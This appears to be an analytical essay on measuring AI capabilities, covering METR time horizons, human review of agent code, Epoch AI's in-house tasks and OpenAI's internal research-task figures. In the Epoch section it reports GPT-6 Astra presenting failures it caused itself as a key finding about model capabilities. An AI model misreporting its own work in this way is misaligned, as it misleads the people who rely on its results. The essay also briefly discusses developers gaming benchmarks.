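Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 10 hours and a β of 0.6. It completes 88% of one-hour tasks, 50% of ten-hour tasks and 23% of forty-hour tasks. Its success rate is 80% on tasks of about two hours, so its 80% horizon is about a fifth of its 50% horizon.

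METR compares a 10-hour horizon to what a new hire or outside contractor could do in 10 hours. Models usually finish much faster than people. An experienced employee who knows the project would also be quicker than a new hire, so a 10-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can replace 10 hours of an employee's normal work. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are also cleaner than most jobs, and even in the original study agents did worse on the messier tasks.

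Long tasks are the weakest part of the data. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks. Of these, 31 take people eight hours or more, but METR had human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes, with a range of 170 to 729. Timing more people is expensive, since having two people attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of specialist labour.

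A developer could also prepare for the test. *How to game the METR plot* criticises it for having only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that mattered most for the leading models of 2025. The topics of these tasks were public, so a company could train on similar material without meaning to.

Two recent reanalyses give more reason to trust the trend in METR's time horizons than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A reported horizon of 10 hours could then be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours.

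Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### The November 2026 update and its judgement tasks

METR published its latest update on 20 November 2026, with a title that describes AI capabilities as improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure". Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, examined public models on work relevant to AI research. The new task set includes much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about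 a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would grow about tenfold in a year.

Models did less well on the judgement tasks. In one, they designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The article also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In Faisal's account, no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work.

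These accounts are not fully consistent. Perhaps a design can be roughly acceptable in quality without being one that METR would run. If so, the models have improved a good deal in a year but still haven't produced anything their intended users want. That would also be a poor result for a human researcher, though not an unusual one for a beginner.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had used a similar task in September to test Claude Opus 5.5 on a dataset of rated conceptual arguments. Ratings collected in advance let a program score a judgement task by checking how closely the model agrees with the raters. But such a test can't measure judgement better than the raters' own, because a model with better judgement would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them.

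METR's tests of individual models show the same unevenness. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritised the wrong information.

In its September test of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. This was mainly because of its results on an open-ended optimisation task, a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, in which contestants train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible. METR still thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research. It evidently doesn't think a strong optimisation result is enough to show that a model can do the rest of a researcher's job.

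Faster progress on checkable tasks may not extend to other work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, areas that developers have targeted and where they can check results automatically. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America.

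### Code that passes the tests but fails review

The clearest way to measure the gap is to grade the same work twice. In 2025, METR scored AI agents' code automatically and then had people review it. The agents did substantially worse under human review.

A later comparison used SWE-bench, where automatic tests check models' repairs to real software. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), the software's maintainers rejected half of the changes that had passed, because the code was poor or broke the project's conventions. At that rate, a model that passes the tests 80% of the time would produce acceptable work only 40% of the time.

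The automatic score can still be useful for comparing models, since their ranking stays the same if every model loses about half of its passes. Maintainers also reject code written by people, so the rejection rate for AI code means little without the rate for human code. Developers can easily fix part of the problem by adding a formatting check or telling the model about the project's conventions.

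Maintainers also care about things nobody has written a test for, such as whether a colleague will understand the code next year. An AtCoder entry doesn't have to meet that standard, because it is scored on hidden inputs and nobody needs to change it afterwards. Winning such a contest is therefore good evidence that a model can find a fast or clever method, but much weaker evidence that it can write software other people will have to maintain.

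### Epoch AI grades models on its own work

Epoch AI moved further away from automatic scoring by giving models tasks its own staff do. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) describes a collection of these tasks, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research projects. Each task has a rubric listing the requirements a human employee would have to meet. A score of 100% means that Epoch would be happy to hand the task over to the model.

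Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average scores, at 65% each. Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, because they may be meeting the easier requirements. The models could suggest promising research directions, for instance, but had trouble turning them into workable experiments.

While running a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' capabilities. A program that checked whether the experiment ran and produced a results table might have passed this work, but someone who understood the experiment's purpose would have seen the problem quickly.

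A second round in November tested newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six recent models met the employee standard on any task. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models at the top of the ECI.

A top score on a scale that combines benchmarks is therefore not enough to show that a model can do a particular employer's work unaided. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work in the October results if a person had submitted it. Such output can still be useful, but somebody has to find and fix each mistake.

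Model rankings also depend on which work a test includes, because a few dozen or a few hundred tasks cover only a small part of real work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law, finance and biology, but called it bad at software engineering. They worked with 14 specialist data suppliers and chose fields where they expect the strongest models to matter most, leaving out industries such as government and real estate. An employer who mainly needs software written might rank the models differently.

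Epoch's result that no model passed any task also needs careful interpretation. Before publishing the October results, Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that models can do makes it more likely that they will fail all the rest, much as ARC Prize's search for tasks that are hard for AI makes low opening scores more likely.

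CASP assessors don't know whose protein structure they are judging, but an Epoch employee comparing Fable 5.1's cluttered graphic with a colleague's clean, simple one can probably guess which is which, and might be harsher or more forgiving as a result. Epoch's employees also wrote the standard, so the results measure the quality Epoch wants, which another firm might find excessive. I'd still put more weight on these results than on another exam score as evidence about Epoch's kind of work, because the people judging the output are the ones who would have to use it.

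Results from older models show that a score on a test battery can differ greatly from performance on paid work. A reader's comment on Hong and colleagues' article cites the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 freelance projects in 23 fields. GPT-5, which scored 57% on Hendrycks and colleagues' battery of human abilities, successfully automated 1.7% of the projects. The two percentages aren't on the same scale, since the battery gives credit for parts of an ability and the index only for finished jobs, but clients have little use for partial ability if the job isn't finished.

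### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026) gives figures on tasks that the company's researchers hand to coding agents at work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of these tasks that agents completed without human help.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
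|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The type of task affected agents' success more than its length did. Agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. That is a gap of 54 percentage points, whereas doubling a task's length lowered success by 11 points in October. Monitoring tasks may also be shorter, which would explain some of the gap, but hardly all of it.

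The poor coding results are a little surprising, given how well models do in coding contests. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the inference tasks as complex. The percentages alone don't explain the failures, but my guess is that contest problems state in full what the program must do, whereas serving code has to fit into a large existing system, where an agent can fail because of something nobody thought to mention.

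In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had achieved its goal of an automated research intern. It defined this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no success rate, so a system can meet it and still fail the majority of four-to-eight-hour tasks. People at OpenAI still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

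A company reporting on itself chooses what to measure and when to publish, but these figures are not especially flattering, so deliberate exaggeration is less of a worry. The researchers also choose which tasks to delegate. They presumably avoid those they expect an agent to ruin, so the success rate across all their work could be lower. They may also delegate harder tasks as agents improve, in which case the rise from March to October would understate the progress.

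### Ramez Naam's critique of the extrapolations

The gap between METR's task-length figure of a working week and OpenAI's result of 46% on tasks of two to four hours has started an argument about forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that influential forecasts greatly overstate the length of task that AI can handle in real research. He doesn't blame the forecasters, who had little real-world data until recently. He thinks benchmarks favour clearly defined tasks because their makers need to score them mechanically.

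Naam uses a model's ECI to estimate the horizon METR would measure for it, then compares this with horizons based on data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the strongest models of early September, he extrapolates a horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure, so the internal horizon would be about 12 minutes. The ratio of 33 is a fairer comparison because it uses matched models.

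One reply is that the 80% threshold makes the gap look larger and progress look slower. A rough calculation from OpenAI's published percentages illustrates this by placing each group of tasks at the logarithmic midpoint of its length range (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours) and drawing METR's curve through the two points.

| Horizon in OpenAI's own work | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
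| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The 80% figures are very approximate because they extend the curve far below the shortest tasks in the data, but the October figure is close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's figures. He is right that progress at 80% has been slow, though it is also true that the 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months. The choice between 50% and 80% matters less for the trend on METR's own tasks, where the 80% horizons are shorter but have also grown exponentially, according to *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*.

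If GPT-6 Astra's working week is 40 hours at the 50% threshold, it is still about 18 times the 2.2 hours estimated from OpenAI's data. So a different threshold explains part of Naam's ratio but leaves much of it unexplained.

Messier tasks probably explain much of the rest. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than real work, and in its January revision it removed or rewrote tasks with confusing descriptions and faulty scoring. Requests from OpenAI's researchers get no such check. Naam considers the objection that some of these requests are impossible. If 15% could not succeed whatever the agent did, the agent would need to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Failures on short tasks could then lower the 80% horizon for reasons unrelated to skill.

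This is a better defence of METR's measurements than of forecasts about replacing researchers. Researchers have to cope with vague or mistaken requests, and a good researcher will often notice that a task is impossible and say so. But agents can also do better than their measured horizons suggest. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR researcher, points out that agents have done some very well-specified projects, such as writing a C compiler, that would take a person weeks or months, though the results weren't perfect. A single horizon can't describe a system whose success depends so heavily on how clearly the task is specified.

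Naam also considers whether Anthropic might be far ahead of the companies whose data he uses. Outsiders can't check this properly. METR studied AI's effect on research at Anthropic with unusual access to internal information, and Newsroom America reports METR's suggestion that AI might be doubling the pace of progress there. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Even the people who saw that evidence could interpret much of it in several ways.
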